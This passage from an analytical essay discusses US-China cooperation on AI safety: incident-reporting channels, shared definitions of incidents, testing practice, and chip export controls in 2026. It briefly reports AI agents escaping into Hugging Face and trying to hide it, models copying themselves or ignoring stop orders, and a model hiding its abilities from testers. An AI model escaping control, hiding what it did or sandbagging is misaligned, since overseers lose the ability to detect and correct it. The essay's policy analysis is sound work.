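The two governments must then agree on which incidents are serious enough to report. California's definition shows how hard this is. It includes loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or is injured. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 hurt nobody, so their escape would not have counted under that heading, although their attempt to hide it might have counted under another. But a duty to report every escape from a test environment would produce many reports of events that harmed no foreigner, and the rival would learn something from each one about how a company tests its models.

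Triolo suggests a trigger between these two, which is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. This would cover the events most likely to look like an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expects the governments to settle on a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. That threshold would be easier to negotiate, but by the time a hospital has shut down, its government already knows something is wrong. The warning would come too late to show good faith, though it could still help stop the damage.

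Someone also has to understand the message. Suppose an American developer finds that one of its agents has got into a Chinese power company's network. The Chinese engineers need to know when it got in, which machines it is using, whether it is still running and how to shut it out. A diplomat could not answer those questions. Triolo thinks technical staff at existing AI safety institutes or new regulators could do this work. The American body would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. China would first have to choose among several bodies.

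Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and says the two leaders should hear quickly about anything affecting nuclear command. Her distinction is sensible, but the victim may not be able to tell at first whether an incident was an accident or an attack. A workable channel would have to let states report incidents before anyone knew which they were, and correct those reports later without being accused of lying.

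Experience with other lines between Washington and Beijing gives some reason to doubt that an AI channel would be reliable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart on a secure line, and China declined the call. The Chinese government tends to treat such contact as something it can withhold to show displeasure. The operators of the Washington-Moscow hotline, by contrast, exchange test messages around the clock, so an interruption would itself be a warning. Routine messages between technicians would give an AI channel the same advantage, and politicians would find it harder to suspend the channel unnoticed.

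Triolo adds that the channel might be useful even when tensions are high, but that whether it lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information. A company that expects its report to reach a foreign intelligence service will report as little as it can.

### Shared terms without shared parameters

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, has suggested that the United States and China agree on shared terms for AI risks without sharing their models' parameters, or weights.

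Shared definitions of AI incidents are less than Hinton wants, but a channel between the two governments would hardly work without them. If one government says that a model "escaped", the other needs to know whether it copied itself to another computer, ignored an order to stop or only used a tool it should not have had. The two governments could define a few grades of incident, agree on what evidence each grade requires and test the definitions on incidents that are already public. Bucknall and colleagues rate such written rules as the least risky area for rivals to work on together.

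Agreement might still be difficult because the two sides have not settled on one name for the technology, and the Chinese word for safety also covers political security. American negotiators would need to make sure that the agreement did not count a chatbot discussing a banned subject as a safety incident.

China's Ministry of State Security, like other such ministries, rarely favours openness, and in September 2026 its minister had described the danger as coming from American models. Since the ministry's own think tank proposed common terms, the idea probably does not alarm the people in Beijing who worry most about secrets. American officials will also notice that the ministry runs much of China's foreign espionage.

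### Talk, warning, methods and research

What the two countries have done so far varies greatly with the kind of cooperation and with who takes part.

| Kind of cooperation | Researchers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Yes, in regular dialogues since 2023 | Yes, in Geneva in 2024 and at three summits in 2026 |
| Warning | Only by publishing what went wrong | Agreed in September 2026; no public sign that the channel is working |
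| Exchange of methods | Yes, through papers and open software | Expected, according to Bessent; none reported |
| Joint research | Yes, mostly at universities | None on AI safety made public |

The nuclear statement of 2024 and the military understanding of 2026 fit none of these rows, since they are promises of restraint.

Bessent's remark is the only sign that the governments might exchange methods, and it concerned tests, not ways of training AI to stay under control. If the American centre hands over a guide that anyone can download, China gains nothing from the meeting. If American and Chinese testers instead explain to each other how they found out that a model was hiding its abilities, both might catch a dangerous system they would otherwise have missed. But some of those explanations would also help developers make their models more capable.

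The two governments also test AI systems for different things. Since 2023, China has required companies to assess and register public chatbots before launch, and much of the testing checks whether the chatbots produce forbidden political content. American government testing has focused on hacking and on biological and chemical weapons, and companies take part voluntarily. It is dangerous to share the questions used to test for weapons knowledge, though these tests would be the obvious overlap. The two sides could more easily compare how they test an open-weight model for loss of control, while keeping private the questions they use to test their own best systems.

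Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic aim for now was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow, because the United States is ahead in the AI race but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

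### Chips and the American lead

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The United States has restricted the sale of its best chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power in data centres abroad. The new rule restricts that remote access and puts exports to several other countries under closer scrutiny. China may still buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, under licence.

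The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent was therefore offering to exchange testing practices with China in the same month that his department was helping to cut off the country's computing power. In his CNBC interview, he said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

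Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to the rule, and The Straits Times says the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport and asked for closer coordination on AI. The meeting also went ahead despite a spying scandal at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just stepped down over a relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. In 1999, a similar mood in Washington ended cooperation between the two countries' nuclear laboratories. The 2026 contacts survived, at least for that week, perhaps because both presidents wanted the trade truce and perhaps because there was so little cooperation to attack.

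The strongest safety argument for keeping a lead is that a country can slow down near the end to make its system safe only if it is well ahead of its rival. The argument depends on the leader actually stopping, and an administration that promises never to hold the technology back has given no sign that it would. The rival might also speed up during the pause, as the trailing country does in one version of Roussel and colleagues' model.

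In principle, a state can use chip controls against a rival and still share safety methods with it. In the earlier example of two equal states racing, giving the rival a better safety method that didn't affect its capability was worth 0.05 to the sharer. If chip controls raise the sharer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, the rival's safety matters less because the rival wins less often, but sharing the method is still worth 0.04. A government that wants to win therefore has no reason to stop sharing methods that don't help the rival win.

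Politics makes it harder for the United States to combine chip controls with cooperation on AI safety. Chinese officials can reasonably ask why they should trust safety advice from a government that is trying to hold their industry back. The controls also restrict safety research, because a Chinese team that studies how large models deceive their testers needs the same chips as a team that makes them more capable. An exemption for safety work would be easy to abuse, since an outsider could not see what the rented computers were doing. Better checks on computing use might one day make such an exemption possible.

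In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that people had to watch it. Mint cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. His two remarks on regulation are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules. That would rule out an international authority, but the two governments could still set up an incident channel or exchange methods, because neither requires a higher authority.

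The Democrats who won control of Congress in November might take the danger of advanced AI more seriously than Trump does, but they might also leave Bessent with less to offer China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that they were signalling a push for stricter controls on high-end chips. One of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The new members take their seats in January, the month the trade truce is due to expire.
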